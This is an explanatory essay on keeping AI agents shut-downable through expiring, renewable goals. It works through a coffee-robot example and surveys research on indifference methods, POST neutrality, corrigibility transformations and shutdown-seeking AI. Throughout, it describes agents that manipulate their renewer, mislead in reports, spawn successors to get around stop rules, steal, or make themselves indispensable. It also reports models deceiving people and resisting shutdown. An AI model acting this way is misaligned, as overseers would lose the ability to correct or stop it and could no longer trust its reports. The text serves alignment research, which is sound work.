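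Most serious AI models learn from many different tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

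Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training runs. If the runs are split evenly among 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them can be strengthened in 1,000 runs. With 1,000 environments, that number falls to 10. A strategy that helps in every environment can be strengthened in all 10,000 runs in both cases.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. Even if an AI is initially very unlikely to reason about reward, sufficiently diverse training can make that reasoning dominant. A toy model can't show how diverse a real system's training would have to be.

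For expiring goals, the prediction suggests including deadlines in as many environments as possible. If stopping on time earns reward in only a few coding tasks, the model may learn it as a habit for those tasks, whereas rewarding it everywhere makes it a strategy that works across environments. Working out what the grader rewards is also such a strategy, and would lead to the same behaviour during training. The prediction also makes leaks more worrying, because if actions before a renewal get credit for reward earned after it in hundreds of environments, seeking renewal becomes a general strategy too.

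### Carlsmith's case against long-term motivations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers should mostly avoid giving AIs long-term goals of their own. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he connects such goals to what he calls ambition, an AI's desire for the power it could gain by defying people. Power is mainly useful for bringing about outcomes, so an AI that, like the laundry robot, doesn't care about distant outcomes has less reason to want power.

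*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, and so will always want more resources. In response, Carlsmith doubts that AIs must have so many preferences, since an AI might care about only one thing, such as reward. He also argues that even if an AI had one ambitious preference, its other motives and the risk of failure could outweigh it, unless taking over had almost no downside.

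Carlsmith notes that models have deceived people and resisted shutdown mostly for recognisable reasons, such as being helpful or completing a task. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal of its own, though he warned that this could change quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are not a clear exception, since they were apparently trying to find out how a scorer graded them.

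Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that companies will deliberately give AIs long-term goals because customers want results that take years. He argues that a goal lasting years still differs from one that covers the whole future, and that AIs with short-term goals could do much valuable work, including alignment research and monitoring other AIs for suspicious behaviour. But he concedes that some AIs will have to pursue long-term outcomes, and that these will have some reason to seek power.

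For these AIs, Carlsmith wants motivations that apply to actions rather than outcomes. A person with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if this will lead them to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI could follow its current instruction even if obeying led someone to shut it down, so that it could never follow another.

An agent might learn its deadline as a rule of this kind, under which it stops if the period is over and nobody has renewed the goal. Unlike the shutdown timer's penalty, this rule gives the agent no reason to take precautions against staying on, because it concerns only what the agent does at that moment. An agent could work on a five-year project under such a rule, one period at a time.

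However, an AI with an unfinished project would have a reason to get around a rule that tells it to stop. Carlsmith describes the worry that an AI barred from one route to its goal will find the nearest route that its rules don't cover. For example, an agent that must stop at six could start another agent at 5:59 to continue the project, then stop as the rule requires. The more such routes there are, the harder it is to write rules that cover them all, so Carlsmith would also restrict what the AI is able to do.

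## Whether the agent gains from being renewed

An agent with an unfinished project doesn't have to break a rule or start a successor to get more time. It can try to make its renewer say yes. What an optimiser gains by trying follows the same formula as its gain from resisting shutdown, with a cost subtracted:

gain = (*q* − *p*) × (*V*(renewal) − *V*(lapse)) − *c*.

Here *p* is the chance of renewal if the agent leaves the renewer alone, *q* is the chance if it tries to influence the decision, and *c* is how much value the agent loses by trying. The agent calculates both values of *V* according to its present goal.

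Suppose the coffee robot's manager decides at noon whether to renew it, and the afternoon is worth 100 cups to the robot if it is renewed and nothing if it isn't. If the robot works all morning, it serves 100 cups and has a 60% chance of renewal. If it takes time out to persuade the manager, it serves 95 cups and has a 90% chance. Persuasion therefore gains it an expected 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25 cups, and would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the morning's total by less than 30 cups.

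The formula treats honest and dishonest influence alike. If the robot could reach the same 90% by making better coffee, but had to give up 20 cups to do it, it would gain 10 cups that way and 25 by charm, so it would choose charm. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that an agent that avoids an early shutdown by satisfying its user isn't resisting shutdown, but an agent that avoids it by manipulating the user is resisting. The difference between satisfying and manipulating a user depends on complicated human preferences, which makes an aversion to manipulation hard to train. Several researchers have therefore tried to change what the agent gains from the outcome.

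### A reward for approval

The most direct design rewards the agent for being renewed. *Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?*, a forum post from 2021, proposes that an advanced AI receive a penalty of −1 every *n* days by default. A panel can vote, for example by a majority of more than 90%, to cancel the penalty and give a reward of +1 instead. The panel promises to do this if and only if the AI hasn't done anything horrible. The AI knows that people give these signals by hand, so it should expect to be worse off if it kills everyone or takes control. If it blocks the penalty but can't forge the reward, it receives neither the penalty nor the reward.

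Approval is worth two points more than silence. If each point is worth 50 cups to the coffee robot, approval is worth 50 cups and silence is worth −50. The difference is still 100 cups, so persuasion still gains the robot 25. Splitting the 100 cups between a reward and a penalty doesn't change the incentive, which depends only on the difference.

The post also proposes that the panel's signals should outweigh everything else the AI cares about, but not by so much that the AI becomes paralysed or fanatical. This gives the AI equally strong reasons to behave well and to get approval by other means. If the difference doubled to 200, the robot would gain 55 by persuasion.

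A reader objected that a very capable AI might deceive or corrupt the panel at least as well as the most skilled human manipulator. It might do things that look good, and even are good, but make later misconduct easier to hide. It could alter itself to ignore the signals, get a person to alter it, or decide it could endure even a severe penalty.

Suggestions in the replies included digital signatures on each signal, a limit on how often the AI could use a signal, and encryption to keep the AI from reading its own code. Panel members could meet in person and question each other to check that nobody had compromised them. The AI would also need more than 90% of the votes, which on a panel of ten means all ten, so trying to corrupt the panel would be risky. An AI with a 90% chance of winning over each member independently would have only about a 35% chance of winning over all of them. But one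 argument might persuade the whole panel, and requiring unanimity makes approval harder for a well-behaved AI too.

Detection would help more. Suppose the coffee robot's manager refuses renewal whenever she notices the robot trying to charm her. Trying stops being worthwhile once she notices more than about 28% of the time, assuming the robot can't get better at hiding what it does.

The discussion left another problem open. An AI whose main goal is to receive the signal might seize control of it, then preserve itself and gather resources so that nobody could ever take the signal away. One participant suggested stopping later rewards from making up for earlier failures, but thought this might leave the AI useless.

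### A new goal for each period

If the robot's goal covers only cups served before noon, it gains nothing after noon whether the manager renews the goal or lets it lapse. Trying to persuade the manager would change its total by 0.3 × 0 − 5 = −5 cups, so it keeps making coffee. The manager can give it a new goal at noon, but the robot's score under that goal doesn't count toward the morning's goal.

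This is the simplest way to remove the incentive. But the manager can't then use the prospect of renewal to encourage good work, so the morning's goal has to include everything she wants the robot to do that morning. The robot also has no reason to clean the coffee machine for the afternoon, even if making one fewer cup before noon would let it make three more after lunch.

The incentive can come back if the robot learned a slightly different goal, as it might if training credited actions before a renewal with reward earned after it. Suppose the learned goal gives each afternoon cup a weight of *w* and each morning cup a weight of 1. Persuasion then gains 30*w* − 5, which is positive if *w* is above one-sixth. If persuasion loses the robot only a tenth of a cup instead of five, a weight of 0.004 is enough.

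### Restarting or extending

The manager could let the robot stop at noon and start it again, or extend its time while it is running. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) notes that changing an agent's goal can be seen as shutting the agent down and replacing it with a different one. On this view, whether the earlier goal counts what happens later matters much more than whether the robot is switched off in between. If the goal is to serve coffee "until the closing time on the schedule", and the manager can change the schedule, an extension adds cups that the present goal counts, so the robot has the full 25-cup incentive to influence her. It has no such incentive if the goal is to serve coffee until noon.

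Renewing the goal early can create the opposite incentive. Suppose the manager gives the robot its afternoon goal at 11:50, and the robot immediately starts cleaning instead of serving five more cups before noon. Judged by the morning goal, renewal at 11:50 is five cups worse than a lapse, so the robot has a small reason to avoid the manager until noon. She can prevent this by deciding early but making the new goal take effect at noon.

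With a shutdown timer, extending a running robot is much worse. The robot's present goal includes a penalty of 60,000 for being on at step 600, so if it expects an extension to keep it running past that step, it has a very strong reason to prevent the extension. Letting it switch off and then restarting it at step 601 avoids this conflict. But if the designer has also applied the penalty to the next 1,000 steps, to stop the robot from restarting itself, the robot has a reason to prevent anyone else from restarting it too.

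The designer could waive the penalty when the manager authorises a restart. If the robot can reliably switch itself off, it scores zero with or without a renewal and has no reason to seek one. But if its off switch fails once in 1,000 times and the waiver would also cover that failure, a renewal spares it an expected loss of 60 cups. The robot would then gain 0.3 × 60 − 5 = 13 cups by persuading the manager, even though it doesn't value the afternoon's work.

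### Compensation

A designer can also leave the later goal in place and cancel its effect on earlier choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the problem with a robot at a concert venue that is meant to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink. It later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. People check the ID of 1% of the guests and penalise the robot if it judged their age wrongly. Half the guests are adults, and appearances are right two-thirds of the time. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough earns the robot about 0.50 per guest, while giving one to everybody earns 0.99 because more guests can then buy drinks.

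Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to give the robot a corrective reward when it moves from the door to the bar. The correction equals the reward the robot would have expected from then on under the old goal, minus the reward it now expects under the new one. An extra wristband raises the expected income from the bar but lowers the correction by the same amount, so the robot goes back to judging guests by their appearance. Once it is at the bar, the correction is fixed and each proper sale still counts, so it serves drinks as before. They prove that an agent with this correction acts optimally for the old goal before the change and for the new goal afterwards.

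For the coffee robot, the morning's goal is worth nothing after noon and the afternoon's goal is worth 100 cups. The correction on renewal is therefore −100, which makes renewal worth the same as a lapse. The designer could instead credit the robot with 100 when its goal lapses. In both cases, the robot gains nothing by persuading someone to renew its goal and loses five cups by trying.

The two versions differ in whether the robot prepares for the afternoon. With a deduction on renewal, cleaning the machine adds three cups to the afternoon and three to the deduction, so the robot gains nothing and doesn't clean. If the designer instead credits the robot on a lapse with what the afternoon would have brought, cleaning raises the credit too. The robot then cleans at 11:59, even if the manager has already told it that she won't renew.

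The compensation for a lapse doesn't have to be exact. With this manager, it can fall short by almost 17 cups before persuasion becomes worthwhile. If the designer gives only 80 cups, renewal is still worth 20 more, and persuasion gains the robot 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 cup. If the compensation is too large by 17 cups or more, and the robot can lower its chance of renewal as easily as it can raise it, the robot gains by provoking a refusal.

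The correction has to match the agent's own expectations, since those determine its choices. It is also fragile, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, an agent could delete it without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest making it more stable by leaving the agent a small share of the new goal's value. With a 1% share, renewal would be worth one cup to the coffee robot, so the robot would gain from persuading someone only if doing so meant giving up less than 0.3 of a cup.

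Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an agent whose reward depends on what would have happened if it had followed a default policy. The coffee robot's score could depend on whether the manager would have renewed it if it had only made coffee all morning. The robot couldn't raise this score by charming the manager, but she wouldn't have real control because her actual decision wouldn't affect the score either. Another of their methods bases part of the reward on events the agent can't influence, such as the random ID checks. A café could have an outside reviewer decide a random 1% of renewals and count only those towards the robot's score.

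An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the renewal channel. Suppose the manager's renewal button breaks and the robot could repair it by giving up one cup. A robot that values renewal would repair a dead button but not one stuck on "renew". An indifferent robot would repair neither. Soares and colleagues found a similar gap in their indifferent agent. In this case the gap matters most when the button is stuck on "renew", because the robot has no reason to report the fault.

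### Neutrality about running time

Compensation works by making two numbers equal, and a small change to either makes them unequal. Thornley proposes an agent whose lack of preference doesn't depend on such an equality. It has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition known as POST. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's life, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can prefer serving 100 cups by noon to serving 95 by noon, but it has no preference between any life that ends at noon and any life that ends at six.

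Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a single score could not produce this pattern. POST agents' preferences follow the same pattern, so they are not ordinary optimisers. A person would start to prefer pistachio if the mint were bad enough, but a POST agent never forms a preference between lives of different lengths, however much one of them improves.

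Thornley argues that the robot would not choose at random whether to manipulate its manager, because a competent agent is never quite certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it gives some probability to a lapse at noon and some to a renewal, so it is choosing between gambles that cover the same set of run lengths.

Thornley then adds a condition, called Neutrality, that competent agents should meet. Suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you have no preference among the flavours on it. You wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, a POST agent that meets this condition never gives anything up to shift probability from one running time to another.

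A neutral coffee robot compares its options separately for each outcome.

| | Serves all morning | Persuades the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Cups if its goal lapses at noon | 100 | 95 |
| Cups if the manager renews it | 200 | 195 |
| Expected cups, counting the chance of renewal | 160 | 185 |

An ordinary optimiser chooses by the bottom row, so it tries to persuade the human to renew its goal. A robot that is neutral about renewal serves all morning instead, because that gives it five more cups than persuading would, whether the goal lapses or is renewed.

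Neutrality alone doesn't settle whether the robot should clean the machine. Cleaning costs one cup if the robot's goal lapses and gains two overall if the manager renews it. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utility across the possible lengths of time its goal could last, using weights that its own actions can't change. With equal weights, cleaning scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the robot cleans. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. That person would still save money but wouldn't pay for protection. Similarly, a neutral robot can prepare for the afternoon, but it won't give up a cup to repair the renewal button if the repair only changes its chance of renewal.

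Such a person might also be reckless, and Thornley accepts that neutral agents would be. In one example, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or $2 by stealing. Theft makes an early shutdown 99% likely, and the agent would earn another $100 if it kept running. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. The threat of a lapse wouldn't deter it either. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, retrain it to care about the law, and try again, since it won't resist. This works only if they can repair the damage it has already done.

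A neutral agent may also try to make a longer life more likely in the cases where it would earn more. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent has already earned $2. Half the time, it will run to the end and earn nothing more. The other half, it will earn $3 more if it runs to the end, but it has an 80% chance of being shut down early. Its average earnings over the cases in which it runs to the end are $2.50. If it first builds a robot that will cut the chance of early shutdown to 20% in the profitable cases, this average rises to $3.33, while its earnings after an early shutdown stay at $2. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. If the robot costs $1, the averages fall to $2.33 and $1, and the agent that weights the two averages equally doesn't build it. Thornley expects such schemes to be expensive or easy to notice in practice.

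Hudson objects that an agent that ignores its real chances may give too much weight to very unlikely outcomes. Suppose the manager has almost decided to close the café, leaving a 1% chance of renewal. With equal weights, the robot would give up ten cups this morning to make 50 this afternoon if it is renewed. Thornley's weights can make a long run count for less, but the agent would keep using them after learning that its chances had changed.

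### Experiments with neutral agents

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained for POST by reducing an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing the same running time. They grouped runs into series of 64 and multiplied the reward in each run by 0.9 raised to a power that grew with the number of times the agent had already chosen that length in the series. For example, after two long runs and no short ones, the multiplier was 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. The agent couldn't tell which run it was in or remember its earlier choices, so it couldn't alternate between lengths. Its best policy was to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it could within that length.

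The main test took place in a small grid with three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. A run ended after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The researchers measured neutrality on a scale from 0 (always choosing the same run length) to 1 (choosing each length half the time). They measured usefulness as the share of coin value the agent collected, out of the total available for the run length it had chosen. They trained ten agents with each kind of reward, for 131,072 runs per agent.

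| | Ordinary reward | Reward for varied lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.9945 |
| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and then took the coin worth 3. The neutral agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the one worth 2 when they didn't. They learned about as fast as the ordinary agents, which Thornley and colleagues take as early evidence that agents can be made neutral with little loss. But their definition of usefulness doesn't count the value an agent gives up by choosing a short run, because they didn't want to reward a preference for long runs. Thorstad is more pessimistic and argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety.

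The method also requires roughly equal rewards for different lengths. In a second test, one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin of varying value. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that value was between 0.1 and 10. An agent renewed a hundred times could earn a hundred times as much as one whose goal lapses after the first period, so a trainer would have to scale down the renewed agent's rewards or discourage repetition more strongly.

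Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On grids the agents hadn't seen in training, those trained for neutrality were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm. In a different test, language models could give something up to influence when they were shut down. Training roughly halved the average probability that they would do so, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to 0 for Llama.

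Giving something up to influence shutdown is very close to what the coffee robot does when it gives up five cups to charm its manager. The result is encouraging because the models hadn't trained on choices of this kind. But a 0.30 probability of making such a sacrifice is still too high for a reliable safeguard.

### Goals that accept updates

Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes almost any goal and produces a version under which the agent gains nothing by avoiding updates. An update is any change to the agent's goal that comes through a proper channel, including an instruction to shut down. The transformation has four steps.

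1. Replace the reward for each action with a prediction of everything the action will eventually earn under the original goal. The agent then only has to maximise its immediate reward, but it makes the same choices as before.
2. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost, through a yes-or-no choice attached to each action. It then has no reason to pay for some other way of avoiding updates.
3. Score every action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did.
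4. Add a small bonus for accepting.

For the coffee robot, the update is the lapse. If it could refuse to lapse without penalty, it would be sure of its 100 afternoon cups. Counting only those cups and the five lost to persuasion, it would score 100 by leaving the manager alone and 95 by persuading her. With a bonus of 1 for accepting a lapse, it does best by leaving her alone and accepting, which scores 101. The robot also cleans the machine, because it values the afternoon as if it were certain not to lapse. Like the robot that receives compensation for a lapse, it would do this even if a lapse were almost certain.

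Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in this sense and loses no performance as long as nobody sends an update. The proof covers goals under which avoiding updates has no value in itself, and assumes that the agent's goal doesn't otherwise affect how the world responds to its actions. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise the reward by using that action to change its own beliefs or goal. An extended version penalises the agent for creating successors that would resist updates, but this requires the designer to know which actions create a successor.

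Hudson tested the transformation in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down on the way to its target. Some tiles gave proper shutdown commands and others improper ones, and the agent could disable either kind by pressing a button. It was supposed to disable only the improper ones. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, but agents with ordinary training, a bonus for accepting updates, or a built-in rule to accept them almost never did.

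In the second test, an agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. With the transformed goal, the agent behaved most like one that had never faced updates. A large bonus for receiving an update also worked fairly well, but the agent often walked past ripe fruit beside it to reach supervised fruit and get the update.

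These were small simulations, and Hudson hasn't shown that the method works on language models. The method is also awkward for expiring goals, because it lets the agent refuse a lapse without penalty and relies on a small bonus to keep it from refusing. If a model learned that it could refuse but didn't learn to value the bonus, it could carry on after its deadline. A separate cutoff would protect against that, but the agent could then no longer refuse without penalty, and might again have a reason to avoid the cutoff.

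### Agents that aim to lapse

The agent that walked past ripe fruit gained too much from being corrected, which is the opposite of the coffee robot's problem. Some researchers would create this incentive deliberately. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of shutting down. Conitzer develops the idea as a safety valve that an AI would trigger if it became more capable than its makers expected.

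Conitzer's design puts the AI in a weak sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, inside a much stronger one. The off switch lies between the two, so the AI does useful work only while it can't escape the inner sandbox. Any dangerous ability should make that escape easy. For example, the designers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into opening pages for it, could then shut itself down at once and would have no need to use its new ability for anything else.

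Conitzer shows that people would never build a dangerous AI this way if four assumptions hold. Every dangerous set of abilities must include a lesser set that is enough to reach the switch. Developers must test an AI at that lesser level before they build a stronger one. The AI must press the switch immediately, and the developers must then stop. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and doubts in particular that people would stop when they could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

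Suppose a lapse is worth 100 to the coffee robot and renewal is worth 0. Charming the manager into renewing would now leave it 35 worse off, since 0.3 × (−100) − 5 = −35. If it could instead lower the chance of renewal from 60% to 30% at a loss of 5, perhaps by insulting a customer, it would gain a net 25, the same as the original robot gained by charm. Thornley and colleagues warn that such an agent might also do serious harm to make sure that nobody could ever turn it back on.

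Required renewal makes a lapse easy to get, so an agent that wants one has less need to provoke people drastically. Conitzer also considers offering shutdown as a reward, so that the AI works because people have promised to switch it off afterwards. But an agent whose goal lapses by default gets this reward without working if nobody renews the goal. To motivate the robot, its manager would have to threaten to renew its goal if it is idle and promise to let the goal lapse if it works hard, the reverse of what she would normally want.

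### When persuasion costs nothing

Most of these designs discourage persuasion only because it uses up time or resources. Hudson notes that the transformed goal doesn't strictly discourage an agent from blocking updates if it loses nothing by doing so, and advises developers to ensure that the agent would lose something by interfering. Thornley's proof likewise covers only cases in which the agent loses something by resisting shutdown.

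An agent can sometimes influence a renewal while giving up almost nothing. If the robot has to write the manager a report at noon anyway, it can leave out the broken cups as easily as it can mention them. The table shows what the robot would gain by persuading her if it had to give up five cups to do so and if it had to give up none, and whether it would clean the machine for the afternoon.

| Design | Gain at a cost of 5 | Gain at no cost | Cleans the machine |
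|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal counts | 25 | 30 | Yes |
| New goal for each period | −5 | 0 | No |
| Deduction on renewal | −5 | 0 | No |
| Compensation on lapse | −5 | 0 | Yes, even if a lapse is certain |
| Neutrality+ | −5 for each outcome | 0 for each outcome | Yes, with equal weights |
| Corrigibility transformation | −5 | 0 | Yes, even if a lapse is certain |
| Shutdown-seeking | −35 | −30 | No |

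Where the gain is 0, the robot has no reason either to mislead the manager or to be honest with her, so a habit left over from training could determine what it writes. The designer could break the tie with a small penalty for each message the robot sends her. A tenth of a cup would be enough, whereas a robot that gains from renewal would keep sending messages until the penalty exceeded 30 cups. But the penalty would also discourage useful warnings, such as a note that the coffee machine is overheating, and it would not affect the wording of reports the robot has to send anyway.

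## How a human decides whether to renew

The coffee robot's manager can judge a morning's work by whether people are drinking the coffee, but most people who decide on renewals will have a harder job. For example, someone supervising an agent that is moving a hospital's records to a new computer system may have to decide several times a day whether to renew its goal, and much of what she knows about its work comes from the agent itself.

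### One renewal, step by step

David Dalrymple, a researcher who publishes online as davidad, advocates the shutdown timer. A reader suggested a shutdown-by-default procedure to him, in which people run an agent for a set number of seconds, after which it pauses. They then deliberate about whether to stop there or give it more time. They don't have to finish everything in the first period, and they can use shorter periods as agents become more dangerous. Dalrymple endorsed the idea, provided that training doesn't credit the agent's actions before a pause for results after it.

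For the hospital agent, which moves records in batches of 1,000, one renewal might go as follows.

1. The agent pauses in a safe state. It finishes its current batch before the deadline, starts no new one, and leaves the staff with a working copy of every record.
2. It reports what it has done, what went wrong, which other agents or programs it has started, and what it would do next.
3. The renewer reviews the work. She compares the report with evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the old system's logs and a random sample of records.
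4. She decides. If she authorises another period, she sets its length and its goal, which needn't be the same as before. If she does nothing, the goal lapses and the staff take over from the last complete batch.

Pausing an agent safely takes some design. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt point out that simply switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Ideally, the agent would end its influence on the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, includes a backup policy that takes over when software can't verify that the agent's usual policy is safe. The backup performs the task less well but has stronger safety guarantees. The hospital agent's backup might let staff read records but change nothing.

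The agent's report is the weakest evidence the renewer has, because an agent that gains from renewal has a reason to make its work look good. Conitzer suggests that an AI might leave behind work designed to trick people into switching it back on, even if they plan to look at the work only after the AI has stopped. A random sample of the work is harder for the agent to prepare for. If 2% of the moved records are damaged, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one damaged record, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

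### Renewal on two levels

Dalrymple said his plan, the Open Agency Architecture, uses this pattern at two levels. Human operators decide every few days whether to redeploy a top-level agent. That agent hands most tasks to narrower agents with much shorter time limits, and automatically decides whether to redeploy those agents.

Suppose the hospital's top-level agent has a goal that lasts three days, and it runs 100 helpers for ten minutes at a time. It makes 43,200 renewal decisions for every one that a person makes. If the person lets its goal lapse, the helpers stop within ten minutes because nothing is left to renew them, provided the agent can't give a helper more time than it has left itself. No human reviews the helpers' renewals, so a faulty helper could keep running for up to three days before a person had a chance to notice.

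*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad's published plan, suggested that the founding coalition might set a much longer top-level time limit of "some number of decades", long enough for researchers to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. Before deployment, software would work out what each stakeholder stood to gain from each candidate policy and select a compromise. The stakeholders would then receive reports on that policy and on where the world was heading without it, and decide by something like a weighted majority vote. Decades give an agent ample time to gain and use power, so the safety of this version depends on checking the policy mathematically against a model of the world before anyone runs it.

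In March 2024, Dalrymple called the draft largely outdated and pointed readers to the ARIA programme, where he proposed guarantees that cover a finite period. Such a guarantee might be that if the records are intact at nine o'clock, the chance of losing any by noon is below some small number. This suits renewal well, because the renewer could refuse any period for which the agent had no guarantee. Groups of stakeholders would also decide whether each new deployment should go ahead.

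ARIA (2025) has since changed the programme's direction, saying that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building mathematical tools, and judged timely international agreement on this way of working less likely than before.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* recommends a similar division of labour. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry them out in small steps, with limits on time and budget. The person deciding whether to renew a goal could then get a second opinion from a system that hadn't done the work. Readers objected that human decisions would make such an organisation too slow to counter a hostile AI, and that even well-behaved agents would be under pressure to win larger budgets. A defender of the proposal estimated that having models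 check each other would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware.

### How long a period should be

More frequent reviews cost more money but catch errors sooner. A simple calculation, using numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how to balance the two.

Let each review cost *c*, and let a period last *T* hours, so reviews cost *c*/*T* per hour. Suppose the agent goes wrong with probability *r* in any hour, and then does *d* worth of damage per hour until the next review, which always catches the fault. A period of *T* hours contains an error with a probability of about *rT*. On average the error begins halfway through and lasts *T*/2 hours. The expected damage is therefore *rT* × *d* × *T*/2 per period, or *rdT*/2 per hour, and the total is

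cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *rdT*/2.

The first term falls as the period gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal, at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*)).

If a review costs $20, the agent has a 1% chance of going wrong each hour, and an error does $400 of damage an hour, the best renewal period is √10 hours, or about 3.2 hours.

| Length of the period | Reviews, per hour | Expected damage, per hour | Total |
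|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $20.00 | $2.00 | $22.00 |
| 3.2 hours | $6.25 | $6.40 | $12.65 |
| 8 hours | $2.50 | $16.00 | $18.50 |
| 24 hours | $0.83 | $48.00 | $48.83 |

The exact length doesn't matter much, since any period between two and five hours costs at most $14 an hour. The square root also makes the answer change slowly. An agent that went wrong a hundred times less often would deserve a period only ten times as long, or about 32 hours. (For long periods, the formula somewhat overstates the damage. At 24 hours, it is about 8% too high.)

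The calculation fails for irreversible harm because it assumes a review stops the damage. Suppose the hospital agent also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour of permanently destroying records worth $1 million. That adds an expected $10 an hour whatever the length of the period, so the best period is still 3.2 hours. If this were the only danger, the cheapest option under the formula would be never to review the agent, since reviews would cost money and prevent nothing. The formula also treats a steady loss of $10 an hour as equal to a small chance of a loss the hospital might not survive.

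Protection against that kind of harm has to be in place before the act. The hospital can, for instance, withhold permission to delete backups or require a person to approve each deletion. A periodic review helps only if the fault appears before the harm is done. If it appears two hours before the records are lost, a review every 3.2 hours will fall within those two hours about 63% of the time, and a review at least every two hours always will. The renewer still has to recognise the fault during the review.

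### The vigilant human

Carey and Everitt define what the renewer has to get right. A human is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever her information implies that letting the agent proceed would be worse on average than shutting it down. She is still vigilant if she sometimes asks unnecessarily.

An agent has shutdown instructability if it keeps its human vigilant, obeys her, and can be stopped without net harm. Obeying includes shutting down any agents it has created. The last condition, called caution, requires that stopping have an expected value of at least zero for people, where zero is a neutral result.

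Carey and Everitt prove that running such an agent does people no harm in expectation. If carrying on would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. People therefore do at least as well as they would if the agent stopped, and caution means that stopping has a value of zero or more.

The guarantee needs constant supervision, which the paper acknowledges may be impractical. The paper also considers an agent that decides for itself when it should stop, such as a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she asks, but shuts down whenever that would be best for her. If she came to value being obeyed for its own sake, this chatbot would not give her what she wanted.

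Requiring renewal makes it easier for a human to be vigilant. A human who always requests shutdown is vigilant under the definition, however little she knows. If the agent stops unless she renews it, she therefore counts as vigilant at the deadline even when she is absent, and she can fail there only by renewing an agent that should have stopped. Between deadlines, she has to be as watchful as someone relying on a stop button.

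An agent that lacks caution could obey every instruction, keep its human well informed, and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose that after six months nobody else at the hospital understands the new records system. The agent's errors cost $20,000 a month, but stopping it would cost $50,000 a month. A vigilant human would renew the agent's goal, even though the hospital would have been better off never using the agent. A cautious agent would have kept the staff able to take over.

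Some manipulation is possible even when all the conditions are met. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human lets it continue because the result is good overall. If the human who renews the goal also sets the next period's length and budget, the agent has more decisions to influence.

Nobody can check vigilance or caution directly, since both depend on what people truly value. The paper suggests some partial aids: AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, developers could train the agent to explain the plan's consequences, and tools that examine a model's inner workings might detect lies. To encourage caution, developers could favour actions with small or reversible effects. Carey and Everitt's guarantee holds only if the human is certain to be vigilant, so they expect some existing methods to fall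 short.

### When people can't afford a lapse

People can become dependent on an agent that does nothing to encourage dependence. Conitzer describes this danger for an AI whose main goal is to shut itself down. The AI works for years because it can't reach its off switch, and people come to rely on it, perhaps for their survival. Then it finds a way to reach the switch. People might go back to a slightly less capable AI. But if the first AI reached its switch because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older AI may now be able to reach its own switch too.

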